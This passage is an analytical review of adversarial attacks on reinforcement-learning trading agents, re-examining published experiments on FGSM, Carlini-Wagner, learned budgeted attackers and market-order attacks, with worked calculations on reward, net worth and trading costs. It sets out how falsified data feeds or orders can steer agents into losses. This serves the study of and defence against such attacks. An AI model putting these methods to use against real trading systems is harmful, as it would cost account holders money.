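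Nehemya and colleagues built the patterns from 120 samples taken over three trading days and tested them on the following six weeks. The change averaged 0.02% of the stock price, compared with up to 0.1% for FGSM on Faghan and colleagues' simple agent. On average, the networks predicted a rise for more than 92% of the attacked samples. The effect was weakest in a week of sharp market falls, when the 25 minutes of data often showed a strong downward trend.

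This 92% includes samples for which the network would have predicted a rise anyway, so it is not an action-change rate. In a further test on 15 stocks in three price groups, the networks predicted a rise for 90% to 94% of samples, but a second measure, which Nehemya and colleagues define as the share of samples misclassified, was only 40% to 44%. Random changes of the same size produced only 16% to 18% on this measure, even though the networks misclassified about a third of samples on clean data. The measure therefore appears to count changed predictions, which makes it the closest equivalent to an action-change rate.

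The random changes are a useful control, which Faghan and colleagues do not report. If random changes alone flip 16% of decisions, careful design explains only part of the effect of an attack that flips 40%. The direction of the flips also matters. Random changes moved the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points on average, because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled.

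A pattern built for one network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% on IBM and Apple shares. The networks had different designs, but Nehemya and colleagues think the pattern transferred so well because the networks shared the code that prepared their inputs. So a dishonest or hacked broker could mislead many customers with one false data feed, particularly if the customers use the same open-source software.

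### What came after FGSM

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with many small ones. It recomputes the gradient after each step and, if the input has moved past the size limit, brings it back within the limit. Faghan and colleagues' repeated attempts with a larger ε differ from PGD, since their printed examples are consistent with a single step from the true bar. According to Schott and colleagues, PGD takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network, compared with one for FGSM and thousands or more for Carlini-Wagner. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies PGD to networks that learn to offset financial risk, and adds an attack that limits how far the whole distribution of data may move instead of limiting each input separately.

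Other methods suit agents that choose actions at random according to probabilities. An attack based on one sampled action exploits only a local weakness, according to Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*. Their method, DAPGD, pushes the whole set of probabilities p away from its original values by maximising the Bhattacharyya distance:

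D = −ln Σ √(p(a | x) · p(a | x′)), summed over all actions a

If an agent always takes the top-ranked action, a larger distance between the action probabilities before and after an attack doesn't necessarily mean that the action changes. Suppose an attack moves the probabilities of three actions from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The distance is about 0.14, but the top action stays the same. A move from 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 changes the top action with a distance of only about 0.001.

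DAPGD also alters each observation separately. *CIVA* (2026), a study of agents that act on images, criticises this because the changes lack coherence over time. It adds that a universal pattern is consistent but cannot adapt to each image. A trading agent's window has a similar problem, since a bar altered at one step is still visible at the next.

An attack can also aim for lower reward instead of a changed action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack on actor-critic agents that follows the gradient from the critic's forecast of future reward back through the actor to the observation, then moves the observation in the direction that lowers the forecast most. The paper also adjusts the attack's strength to each state, because a fixed strength can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. It tests this on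 a simulated running robot, to train more robust agents. Against a trader, such an attack would favour the changes that the critic forecasts to be costly.

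## When total reward and net worth rank the same attacks differently

Faghan and colleagues plotted only total reward for their buy-wait-sell agent. They plotted both total reward and net worth for the TensorTrade agent under the same attacks, and the two measures ranked the attacks differently.

### Ten days of bitcoin trading

The TensorTrade agent starts with 10,000 dollars and 10 bitcoin and trades once an hour for 250 hours, on prices from the start of 2020. Its reward comes from TensorTrade's "risk-adjusted" scheme, a version of the Sharpe ratio. It trained briefly, for 100 episodes of 250 steps, and its memory held only the last 1,000 steps, or four episodes.

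Faghan and colleagues then compared a clean run with runs at attack probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per step. They show the results only as curves, so the values below are approximate readings from the axes, and most could be off by up to a fifth. Each value is roughly the largest gap between any attacked run in the plot and the clean run, which may differ from the gap at the end. A minus sign means the attacked run was behind the clean run.

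| Attack | Total reward | Net worth, dollars | Share of starting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, non-targeted | −3 million | −250 | −0.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, non-targeted | −140 million | −20 to +60 | −0.02% to +0.07% |
| FGSM, targeted | −20 million | −2,000 | −2.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | −140 million | −1,400 | −1.7% |

The last column depends on the price of bitcoin, which the paper does not give. Bitcoin traded at about $7,200 at the start of January 2020, which would make the starting account worth about $82,000. At $10,000 per bitcoin, the account would be worth $110,000, and the largest loss would be 1.8% instead of 2.4%.

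By total reward, Carlini-Wagner was far more harmful than FGSM. Its reward gap was about seven times as large in the targeted attacks and more than forty times as large in the non-targeted ones. By net worth, FGSM was more harmful in both cases. The non-targeted Carlini-Wagner attack produced the oddest result. The agent fell 140 million behind in reward, but its account was never more than about 20 dollars behind and was at one point about 60 dollars ahead. The attack that cost the agent the most money ranks third of the four by reward, and the one that cost it the least ties for first.

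Total reward and net worth rank the two FGSM attacks the same way. The targeted attack did about seven times as much damage as the non-targeted one measured by total reward, and eight times as much measured by net worth.

All of the losses are small compared with the ordinary changes in such an account's value. Someone who holds 10 bitcoin loses 250 dollars when the price falls by 25 dollars, and 2,000 dollars when it falls by 200 dollars, a drop of less than 3%.

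### The trades behind the money

In the non-targeted attacks at every step, each method changed the type of action only six times. Faghan and colleagues print examples of the changed actions, and the action numbers reveal roughly how large the trades were. The paper lists the parts of an action in the order stop-loss level, take-profit level, trade size, and buy or sell. If the program numbers the actions in that order, buying and selling alternate and the trade size goes up by a tenth of the balance with every second number. The buy and sell labels in the examples all fit this pattern. The trades would then be:

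| Step | Attack | Action on true data | Action on false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | FGSM | spend 80% of dollars | sell 30% of bitcoin |
| 43, 97 and 105 | FGSM | sell 80% of bitcoin | spend 80% of dollars |
| 83 | both methods | sell 30% of bitcoin | spend 70% of dollars |
| 89 | Carlini-Wagner | spend all dollars | sell 10% of bitcoin |
| 115 | Carlini-Wagner | sell 20% of bitcoin | spend 80% of dollars |
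| 219 | Carlini-Wagner | sell 10% of bitcoin | wait |

FGSM stopped the agent three times from selling most of its bitcoin. If the account holds 10 bitcoin, blocking an 80% sale leaves the agent with 8 bitcoin it would have sold, and until it sells them it loses 800 dollars for every 100 dollars the price falls. The sales that Carlini-Wagner blocked were for 30% or less of the agent's bitcoin. Its changes at steps 83 and 89 may also have partly cancelled out, because the first made the agent buy instead of sell and the second, six hours later, made it sell instead of buy. The paper does not match the examples to particular runs, so this only partly explains why FGSM cost more, and it does not explain why Carlini-Wagner had such a large effect on reward.

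### Where rewards in the millions come from

An hourly Sharpe ratio is usually below 1, so 250 of them should add up to a few hundred at most. But in the paper's plot of the delay attack, the TensorTrade agent's total reward reaches about 140 million. The simple agent, which uses a different reward, reaches a total of only about 80 after more than 30,000 steps.

The explanation probably lies in the program that computes the reward. In TensorTrade's *risk adjusted returns* source code, which has a 2019 copyright notice, the reward is the average of all hourly changes in net worth so far, in dollars, divided by their standard deviation plus 10⁻⁹. This version is very unlikely to produce a reward in the millions, because the 10⁻⁹ matters only when the standard deviation is almost zero, and the value of an account that holds bitcoin changes by a different amount nearly every hour.

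Faghan and colleagues describe using a different version, which adds a small number to the numerator as well as the denominator, but they do not state the size of that number or how many returns go into each ratio. One clue to the number of returns is that SimpleProfit, a related reward in TensorTrade's older code, looked back just one step by default. SimpleProfit rewards the agent for increasing its net worth. The older code measured that increase in dollars, while TensorTrade's later documentation, *Reward Scheme*, describes it as a percentage change.

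Suppose that the risk-adjusted reward in the experiment also used percentage changes and looked back one step. The standard deviation of a single return is zero if the program divides by the number of returns. (The 2019 code divides by one less than that number, which would give no value at all for a single return.) With a constant of 10⁻⁹ in both places, the reward becomes

r_t = (ρ_t + 10⁻⁹) / (0 + 10⁻⁹) = 1,000,000,000 × ρ_t + 1

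where ρ_t is the account's return in that hour. An hour with a gain of 0.1% would earn a reward of about a million.

If this formula is right, a million points of reward correspond to 0.1% of the account, or about 82 dollars. In the results, the non-targeted FGSM attack reduced net worth by about 83 dollars for every million points of reward it removed, and the targeted attack by about 100 dollars. This is a good match given that the numbers were read from the axes of plots. The peak reward of 140 million points would correspond to hourly returns that add up to 14%, which is plausible for an account that starts mostly in bitcoin.

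Other settings fit much worse. With one return measured in dollars, each dollar gained would add a billion points to the total reward, and the losses from FGSM would have subtracted hundreds of billions. With two or more percentage returns in each ratio, rewards in the millions would require almost identical hourly returns.

TensorTrade's own demonstration also produced very large negative rewards without any attack. In *Renderers and Plotly Chart*, the developers trained the built-in DQN agent in July 2020 with the same starting portfolio, action scheme and reward scheme, but on different bitcoin prices. They ran two training sessions of two 200-step episodes each, and the program printed a single unlabelled number after each session. These numbers, −125,697 and −122,271, are far too large in magnitude to be ordinary Sharpe ratios or a sum of 400 of them.

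If the formula is right, the agent's reward did not adjust for risk, because a single return has no volatility. TensorTrade's documentation nevertheless says the scheme penalises volatile strategies. By contrast, *ΑΙΑI Presentation* (2024), a set of slides, treats the need for returns over a long period as a drawback of using the Sharpe ratio in training, and proposes a window that changes size during an episode.

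### A gap that does not fit

The reward formula makes the reversal harder to explain. If reward was the hourly return multiplied by a billion, total reward should rank the attacks in almost the same order as net worth. The two can differ slightly because summing hourly returns ignores compounding, but with typical hourly moves of half a percent, the difference is only about 0.3 percentage points over 250 hours.

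For the Carlini-Wagner attacks, the predicted and plotted changes in total reward are much further apart than that. The targeted attack's loss of 1,400 dollars should have lowered total reward by about 17 million, but the plot shows a drop of about 140 million. For the non-targeted attack, the formula predicts something between a loss of 0.2 million and a gain of 0.7 million, but the plot again shows a loss of about 140 million.

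The two attacks had very different effects on the account but produced almost the same gap in reward, which is suspicious. The gap is also about as large as the highest total in the delay plot. If that total belongs to the clean run, the agent earned almost no reward in the Carlini-Wagner runs. But if the agent's returns had really added up to zero while the clean run's added up to 14%, it would have ended more than 11,000 dollars behind the clean run, and neither attack left it nearly that far behind.

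An inconsistency in how the program computed or recorded reward would explain this better than a collapse in trading. For example, if the Carlini-Wagner runs used a longer window, their rewards would have been ordinary Sharpe ratios. A total of a few hundred would look like zero next to 140 million, and the plotted gap would be almost exactly the clean run's total. Faghan and colleagues do not discuss the size of the gap. This explanation depends on an assumed bitcoin price and a reconstructed formula, so only the original code or a rerun could confirm it or rule it out. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that an attack can wipe out an agent's reward without reducing its net worth. The invented examples given earlier for profit booked on selling and for the Sharpe ratio are better evidence that the two measures can disagree, because they follow from the formulas.

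### Missed losses and false alarms

Faghan and colleagues conclude that total reward "may not alert human traders of the severity of impact" on the assets tied to the agent. They worry that a trader will see a tolerable drop in reward and miss a serious loss of money. The targeted attacks give this concern some support. FGSM looked much milder than the other method when judged by reward, but the agent lost about 600 dollars more under it.

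Considered by itself, though, the targeted FGSM attack lowered total reward enough to have given a fair idea of how much of the agent's profit was lost. The drop of 20 million was about 14% of the clean run's total reward, if that total was 140 million. The 2,000 dollars lost were 2.4% of the starting account but, on the same reading, about 17% of the clean run's profit.

The non-targeted Carlini-Wagner attack would have caused the opposite mistake, which the authors do not mention. A trader who watched only reward would have thought the agent had stopped working, when its account was within about 60 dollars of the clean run. A researcher might likewise choose Carlini-Wagner as the stronger attack to defend against, when FGSM was losing the agent more money. Even if the mismatch between reward and net worth comes from a recording error, it could still mislead anyone who relies on the recorded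 reward.

### How much one experiment can support

The non-targeted results depend on very few trades:

| Chance of attack per step | FGSM: changes of action type | Carlini-Wagner: changes of action type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

One of the three FGSM curves therefore depends on a single change of action type. The Carlini-Wagner plots have no curve for a probability of 0.1, presumably because all 17 attempts failed.

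With so few trades changed, the result depends largely on how the price moves in the hours after each one. If the attacked agent holds one bitcoin more than the clean one, every one-dollar move in the price changes the gap in net worth by a dollar, so a lead of 60 dollars could become a deficit within an hour. Faghan and colleagues tested one trained agent on one set of prices and show no error bars, so their results cannot establish that FGSM usually costs the agent more than Carlini-Wagner. It would help to repeat the attacks from many starting dates and to measure the loss from changing six randomly chosen trades.

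The paper also has no net-worth plot for the delay attack, so the dollar loss from stale data is unknown. In the net-worth plot for targeted FGSM, the legend labels the curves as non-targeted. The caption and the much larger losses suggest that the legend is wrong, but the error adds to the doubt about how carefully the authors matched runs to plots.

Later work has not settled the question. In another version of the paper, Faghan and colleagues add an attack that imitates the agent's policy, but they do not mention the conflict between reward and net worth in the abstract. Ataiefard and Hemmati averaged their results over 50 episodes and found that their attacks lowered both rewards and returns. However, they attacked different agents, and did so by trading in a simulated market, so their study is not a replication. Two of those agents were rewarded for the change in portfolio value, so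 their reward and net worth could not have conflicted.

An exact rerun would need the 2020 version of TensorTrade, including its DQN agent. The developers have since deprecated the built-in agents in favour of Ray, a separate system for training agents (TensorTrade, *Train and Evaluate using Ray*). Newer software may make the problem less common. TorchTrade, another trading library, uses logarithmic return as its default reward, which ranks single runs in the same order as final net worth, but it also offers a running Sharpe ratio (TorchTrade, *Reward Functions*).

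## Attacks on portfolio weights, and the part played by trading costs

Faghan and colleagues' results for the TensorTrade agent depended on a few changed trades. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Management Strategy*, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked an agent that can reallocate its whole portfolio every minute. Their strongest attacks made it lose nearly all of its money, mostly through the costs of unnecessary trades.

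### An agent that sets portfolio weights

The victim divides its money among 11 Taiwanese assets and revises the division each minute. Its action is a list of portfolio weights, meaning the share of the account to hold in each asset. It extends the design of Jiang and colleagues, whose cryptocurrency agent chose among 11 coins every 30 minutes. In that design, identical small networks each study the history of one asset and give it a score s. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

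wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

With two assets, equal scores give equal weights, and a lead of 3 points gives the leading asset about 95% of the money. A false observation that reversed this lead would move about 90% of the account from one asset to the other.

The action-change rate is of little use for such an agent, because almost any perturbation shifts the weights slightly. Turnover is more informative, since it measures how much the agent trades. *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) defines it as

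turnover = Σ |new weight of asset i − weight of asset i just before trading|

The weights just before trading differ from the ones the agent last chose because prices have moved since then. If an account is split evenly between two assets and only the first rises, by 10%, its weight becomes 52.4% without any trade. Turnover is 0 if the agent does nothing and 2 if it makes a complete reversal, selling everything and buying other assets with the proceeds.

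### An attacker that learns when to act

Chen and colleagues' attacker alters the order volumes that the victim observes, within a total budget. It is also a reinforcement learning agent, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. It can therefore learn which changes lead to losses later, whereas FGSM is designed to shift the network's output as much as possible at one moment.

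A large part of the attacker's problem is choosing when to attack. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) describes two older rules that conflict. One is to attack when the victim strongly prefers a particular action, because a mistake should then do more harm. The other is to attack when the victim's action values are close together, so that the attack is harder to notice. Both rules need a threshold set by hand.

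Li and colleagues replace the threshold with a DQN that decides at each step whether to attack. Its reward is

α × (success rate − attack rate) + (1 − α) × (share of the possible reward lost)

The success rate is the share of attacks that changed the victim's action, and the attack rate is the share of steps attacked. An attacker that acts on 20 of 100 steps and changes the action 15 times has a first term of 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, before the paper's rounding. This term rewards the attacker for changing decisions even if the changes do no harm, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker is rewarded only for the victim's losses.

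Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the attacker. The greedy version tries to do damage without considering how much of its budget is left, so it may run out before a better opportunity comes. The other observes its remaining budget and can learn to hold back. *Learning to Attack* (2026), which concerns a simpler kind of learning system, expresses the same idea as a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. The attacker skips any opportunity worth less than the threshold, and it may stop early if further attacks would not be worthwhile. It has little reason to save near the end of an episode, since unspent budget is worth nothing afterwards.

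### What the attacks took from the account

FGSM lowered accumulated portfolio value, which is final value divided by starting value, by 0.38 on average. Iterated FGSM, which takes several smaller steps, lowered it by 0.40, and the learned attacks lowered it by about 0.99. With a trading cost of 0.25%, the learned attacks left the victim with about 3.6% of its starting money.

If these averages refer to the same clean runs, the clean agent ended at about 1.03, and the other final values follow by subtraction:

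| Run, with trading costs | Final value | Share of the clean run's final value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | about 1.03 | 100% |
| FGSM | about 0.65 | 63% |
| Iterated FGSM | about 0.63 | 61% |
| Learned attacks | about 0.036 | 3.5% |

The size of the learned attacks' advantage depends on how it is calculated. Their reduction of 0.99 is about two and a half times the reduction from either form of FGSM. In logarithmic returns, which Jiang and colleagues use to reward their agent, the damage is about seven times that of FGSM. The abstract gives the advantage as more than 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the advantage of about 150% calculated from the averages.

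Subtraction also hides differences between strong attacks, because no attack can take more than the account holds. Attacks that leave 0.04 and 0.02 reduce the final value by almost the same amount, although the second leaves half as much money. The average reductions are therefore a poor test of whether observing the remaining budget helps the attacker.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage over FGSM comes from planning. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes reinforcement learning as gradually becoming more effective than traditional optimisation within a size limit, and Chen and colleagues' results fit that description. But their learned attackers differ from FGSM in both their goals and their timing. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a study of attacks that jam the signals of control systems, isolates the value of planning better. It compares a learned attacker with a rule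 that looks one step ahead and has the same information. It also includes an attacker that ignores the state of the system and a baseline with no attacker.

The attacks had a weaker effect on a portfolio of currencies. If the losses came mainly from trading costs, this would mean that, at the same cost rate, the attacker caused less turnover. Calmer prices alone would not explain the difference, because the fee for a complete reversal is the same in a calm market as in a volatile one.

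### How trading costs emptied the account

After the learned attacks, the victim had about 92% of its starting money when there were no trading costs, and about 3.6% when there were.

The usual formula for the cost of a trade is

value after trading = value before trading × (1 − c × turnover)

where c is the cost rate. At 0.25%, a complete reversal costs 0.5%, because the agent pays once to sell and once to buy. Jiang and colleagues calculate the cost more exactly, by allowing for the fact that the selling fee leaves less money to spend. Their method gives a factor of 0.9975², or 0.995006, instead of 0.995.

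The number n of complete reversals that would turn 0.92 into 0.036 follows from

0.92 × 0.995ⁿ = 0.036

n = ln(0.036 / 0.92) / ln(0.995) ≈ 646

The victim could have made about 6,460 trades that each moved a tenth of the account, which would have cost nearly the same as 646 complete reversals.

An agent that trades every minute can reach this total quickly. The Taiwan Stock Exchange is open from 9:00 to 13:30, according to TWSE's *Trading Mechanism Introduction*, which makes 270 minutes a day. At one complete reversal a minute, 646 reversals would take about two and a half days. Over 20 trading days, the victim would have to make one about every eight minutes, or move about 12% of its account each minute.

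The attacker's reward helps to explain why it would find this route. If the victim keeps the reward used by Jiang and colleagues, the attacker receives

−ln(share of the account left after costs) − ln(growth of the portfolio from price changes)

The first term is positive whenever the victim trades, whatever prices do next, while the second is positive only if the victim's holdings fall in value. To cause an extra 0.5% loss in one minute through a bad choice of assets, the attacker would have to move the victim into assets that did half a percentage point worse than its old ones in that minute. That requires some ability to predict prices, which the attacker doesn't need to make the victim trade back and forth.

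Comparing 0.92 with 0.036 separates costs from bad decisions imperfectly. The victim and the attacker may both behave differently when trading is free, so the two results could come from different sequences of trades. *AEL* (2026), which studies portfolio agents that are not under attack, avoids this problem by recording how the weights changed in one run and then subtracting costs at several rates, from zero to 0.20% of turnover. The same calculation for a clean run and an attacked run would show how much of the extra loss came from extra trading.

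Some unattacked agents lose little to trading costs. The agent in *Foresee to Trade* (2026) kept more than 95% of its return in four of five portfolios, and 84.9% in the fifth, when the cost of each purchase or sale rose from 0.01% to 0.50%. The higher rate is twice the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The two agents traded different assets, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an agent that trades sparingly can keep most of its profit even when costs are high.

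People also lose money by trading too much. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading records of investors in Taiwan and found that individuals as a group lost 3.8 percentage points a year. UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market* puts the total loss at 32 billion US dollars between 1995 and 1999 and lists commissions and transaction taxes among the causes. The figure also includes losses from poor trades and bad timing.

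### Whether 0.25% is a realistic cost

Jiang and colleagues chose a rate of 0.25% because it was the highest commission at Poloniex, a cryptocurrency exchange. Later researchers have used the same rate for other agents, but trading costs in Taiwan are structured differently. Interactive Brokers' *Taiwan Stock Exchange and Clearing Fee* lists an execution fee of 0.02% on each trade and a tax of 0.3% on sales of shares. The tax is halved for day trades and is 0.1% for exchange-traded funds.

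The next table applies these charges to 646 complete reversals, starting from the 0.92 that remained without costs. It leaves out the broker's commission.

| Type of trade | Cost of a complete reversal | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| No costs | 0% | 0.92 |
| Exchange-traded funds | 0.14% | 0.37 |
| Shares, day trades | 0.19% | 0.27 |
| Shares, full tax | 0.34% | 0.10 |
| Rate in the experiment | 0.50% | 0.036 |

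At the day-trading rate, the victim would have kept more than seven times as much money as it did in the experiment, but it would still have lost almost three quarters of its account. An attacker and a victim trained at that rate might also have behaved differently.

Jiang and colleagues assume that every trade goes through at the last price, which is reasonable for a small account that trades occasionally. But an agent that repeatedly sold everything it owned would usually get slightly worse prices each time, so its true costs could be higher than the fees alone.

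### Drawdown and the negative Sharpe ratio

Chen and colleagues also measured maximum drawdown and the Sharpe ratio. An account that falls from 1 to 0.036 has a maximum drawdown of at least 96.4%. The run without costs ended at 0.92, so its maximum drawdown was at least 8%, though the account may have fallen further before it recovered to that value.

The Sharpe ratio is harder to use here because it can favor the riskier agent when average returns are negative, as they are for an account that loses 96% of its value in small steps. Suppose that two attacked agents each lose 0.5% a minute on average, which is the cost of one complete reversal, and that the risk-free rate is zero. If the standard deviation of returns is 1% for the first agent and 5% for the second, their Sharpe ratios are −0.5 and −0.1, so the second agent scores better.

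An agent with larger losses can also have a higher Sharpe ratio. An agent that loses 1% a minute with a standard deviation of 10% also has a ratio of −0.1, although it loses money twice as fast as the first agent. A researcher who ranked attacks by how far they lowered the Sharpe ratio would then rank the less harmful attack as stronger.

Israelsen's *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio* (2005) proposed changing the denominator to correct such rankings. In the version that CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) describes, the standard deviation is raised to the power +1 when the average excess return is positive and −1 when it is negative, so a negative return is multiplied by the standard deviation instead of divided by it. With returns in per cent, the first two agents score −0.5 and −2.5, and the riskier one ranks lower.

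This correction works for ranking losing accounts but not for measuring the damage from an attack. The score of a profitable clean run is an ordinary ratio, which has no unit, but the score of a losing attacked run is a product of two returns, so its size depends on the unit. If the returns are written as decimals instead of percentages, −2.5 becomes −0.00025. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore give a meaningless number.

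A blog post published by The Spaulding Group accepts negative ratios as correct, though its writer once saw them as a problem. In a message quoted there, William Sharpe, who devised the ratio, explains that it compares funds after each is mixed with treasury bills to reach the same risk. The fund with the higher ratio gives the better, or less bad, average return for that risk. In the example above, an investor could put a fifth of the money into the second agent and keep the rest in cash. The mixture would have a standard deviation of 1%, the same as the first agent, but would lose only 0.1% a minute, so the second agent is the better choice for that investor. But the owner of an attacked account did not hold four fifths of it in cash, and the ratio does not show what that owner lost. The average return and the standard deviation are easier to interpret when reported separately.

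### Free cancellations in a 2016 market

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can cancel its orders at no cost. In a real market, another trader might fill an order before the attacker cancels it, leaving the attacker with assets it did not want or without assets it wanted to keep. A budget on order volume limits how much the attacker can distort the data, but it does not measure the attack's financial cost.

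The authors also note that their data come from an auction market in 2016, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange collected orders and matched them together in repeated auctions. The exchange switched to continuous trading during the day on March 23, 2020, according to TWSE's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). The auctions it replaced had run every five seconds. Under continuous trading, an order can be filled as soon as a matching one arrives, so the assumption of free cancellation needs a new test. The exchange still uses auctions at the open and the close, and during the two-minute pauses that follow sharp price moves.

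## Attacks made by trading in the same market: the victim's loss and the attacker's bill

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could cancel its orders for free, so the experiment doesn't measure what the attack would cost. Ataiefard and Hemmati made their attacker trade with its own money in a market that reacts to its orders, and they report both its losses and the victim's. Their headline figures make the attack look cheaper and more damaging than their tables support.

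### Three victims in three simulated markets

The experiment ran in ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which many programmed traders send orders to a simulated exchange. The three markets contain different mixes of these traders. Each episode is one trading day, from 9:30 to 4:00. The results for each victim in each market cover 50 episodes.

The baseline victim is an ordinary actor-critic agent. The ensemble victim uses whichever of three actor-critic algorithms is performing best, and the industrial victim is a company's own agent with confidential improvements. The attacker is also an actor-critic agent. It trained on four days of market data and starts with as much money as its victim. Its reward at each step is

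R = α × (Balance + P − P̂) + |π(a | S) − π(â | Ŝ)|

Balance is the attacker's cash, and α is a scaling factor. In the last term, π(a | S) is the probability that the victim's network assigns to action a in market state S, and π(â | Ŝ) is the probability it assigns to action â after the attacker's order changes the state to Ŝ. The attacker's reward is therefore higher when its order shifts these probabilities.

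P and P̂ are less clear. The paper defines them as the value of an agent's shares before and after the attacker acts. If the shares are the attacker's own, the minus sign means that the attacker is rewarded when its holdings lose value. The formula makes more sense if the shares are the victim's, and the paper says that the reward accounts for the losses caused by the victim's changed decisions.

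### How grey the box is

Ataiefard and Hemmati call the attack grey-box, but the last term of the reward uses probabilities that an ordinary trader would not see. It also compares the same moment with and without the attacker's order, and a real trader would see only one of the two.

The attacker needs a copy of the victim that it can query during training, but not the victim's weights, so the attack requires less access than a white-box attack. A real attacker might train against an imitation of the victim instead, and the experiment does not measure how much weaker the attack would then be.

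After training, the attacker still needs to see the victim's actions. This would be hard on an ordinary exchange because, as Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof*, public market data are anonymous and nobody can trace two orders to the same trader.

### Changed probabilities and lower rewards

The first two results concern the victim's decisions and its reward. The change in action probability is the average over all steps of

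|π(a | S) − π(â | Ŝ)| / π(a | S)

This measure compares the probabilities of the chosen actions, so it is not an action-change rate. If the victim would have bought with probability 0.6 and still buys under attack, but with probability 0.4, the measure records a 33% change even though the trade is the same. If the victim switches from buying with probability 0.6 to selling with probability 0.6, the measure records no change.

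The table shows this measure with the mean reward per step and the average cut in the victim's returns.

| Victim and market | Change in probability | Mean reward, clean | Mean reward, attacked | Cut in returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 | 46.9% | 0.541 | −0.484 | 82.9% |
| Baseline, 2 | 47.3% | 0.318 | −1.093 | 95.4% |
| Baseline, 3 | 39.8% | 0.332 | −1.146 | 85.6% |
| Ensemble, 1 | 30.2% | 0.727 | −0.051 | 74.1% |
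| Ensemble, 2 | 27.4% | 0.611 | −0.823 | 75.3% |
| Ensemble, 3 | 28.5% | 0.698 | −0.983 | 73.9% |
| Industrial, 1 | 22.1% | 0.598 | −0.291 | 71.1% |
| Industrial, 2 | 16.2% | 0.919 | −1.094 | 63.7% |
| Industrial, 3 | 25.3% | 0.859 | −0.432 | 65.7% |

Across the nine rows, the mean reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711, the 214% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Clean and attacked rewards differed clearly for every victim in a statistical test.

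The reward and return columns are hard to reconcile. The baseline and ensemble agents receive the change in portfolio value as their reward, so a negative mean reward should mean that they lost money. If a profitable agent starts to lose money, its returns have fallen by more than 100%. Yet the average cuts are all below 100%, and the largest single-episode cut exceeds 100% in only one of the nine rows, at 101.43%. The recorded rewards must therefore differ from the stated formula. For example, if the program subtracted an average from the rewards before recording them, a small profit could appear as a negative reward, but the paper does not mention such a step.

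The industrial agent, whose reward formula is confidential, lost the most reward in market 2 and the least in market 1, but the order of the three markets was reversed for its returns. This is a second case, after Faghan and colleagues' TensorTrade agent, in which reward is a poor guide to how much money the agent loses. This result rests on more episodes than theirs, but the drops in returns differ by only a few percentage points, so another set of episodes might change their order.

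### The 139% cut in profit

Ataiefard and Hemmati measure lost returns in two ways. The cumulative reduction, used in the table above, compares whole episodes:

CR = average over episodes of (P − P̂) / P

Here P is the victim's return in the clean run and P̂ is its return under attack. The other measure, AOR, applies the same formula to the return at each step and averages the results.

According to the abstract, the attack reduced the baseline agent's potential profits by 139.4%. That figure is the AOR averaged over the three markets, while the cumulative reduction for the same agent averages 87.9%. If the agent would have earned $1,000 without the attack, a cut of 87.9% leaves it with a profit of $121, but a cut of 139.4% would leave it with a loss of $394.

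The two measures differ because AOR gives steps with tiny returns as much weight as steps with large ones. Suppose the clean agent earns $1 at one step and $99 at the next, while the attacked agent loses $1 and then earns $49.50. The cuts are 200% and 50%, so the AOR, which is their average, is 125%. But total profit falls from $100 to $48.50, a cut of 51.5%.

It is also unclear whether the reported AOR is the best result among the 50 episodes, as stated in the paper's text, or the average, as stated in the heading of the results table. The cumulative reduction better summarizes what the victim lost over the day.

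### The attacker's own loss

The attacker lost between 14% and 43% of its starting budget. Ataiefard and Hemmati compare this loss with the victim's and conclude that the attacker consumed "427.77%" less budget than the baseline agent. That figure is wrong, because one loss cannot be more than 100% smaller than another. They divided the victim's 87.94% by the attacker's 16.66% and subtracted one, which gives how much larger the victim's percentage loss was. The attacker's percentage loss was 81% smaller than the victim's.

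| Victim, average of three markets | Cut in victim's returns | Attacker's loss | Paper's "less budget" | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.9% | 16.7% | 427.77% | 81% |
| Ensemble | 74.5% | 25.9% | 187.16% | 65% |
| Industrial | 66.8% | 40.0% | 66.97% | 40% |

Even the corrected percentages can't be compared directly as amounts of money, because the victim's is a share of the profit it would have made and the attacker's is a share of its starting money. Suppose both start with 100,000 dollars and the victim would earn 2% in a day without the attack. The attack then costs the victim about 1,760 dollars of its 2,000-dollar profit and the attacker about 16,700 dollars.

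The two losses would be equal only if the clean baseline agent earned 19% of its capital in one day, the clean ensemble agent 35%, and the clean industrial agent 60%. The paper's tables do not include the clean returns, but daily returns that high would be extraordinary in a real market, so the attacker probably lost more money than its victims. Such an attack would make sense only for someone who benefits in another way, such as a competitor or a trader with a separate position that gains from the price changes.

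The attacker's reward doesn't reflect this cost either. The attacker's mean episode reward was between 0.84 and 0.98 against every victim, although it lost, on average, more than twice as much against the industrial agent as against the baseline.

### Who took the victim's money

An attacker could hurt a victim simply by selling it overpriced shares. To check for this, Ataiefard and Hemmati calculated what they call the loss hit ratio:

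loss hit ratio = returns from trades with the attacker / total returns

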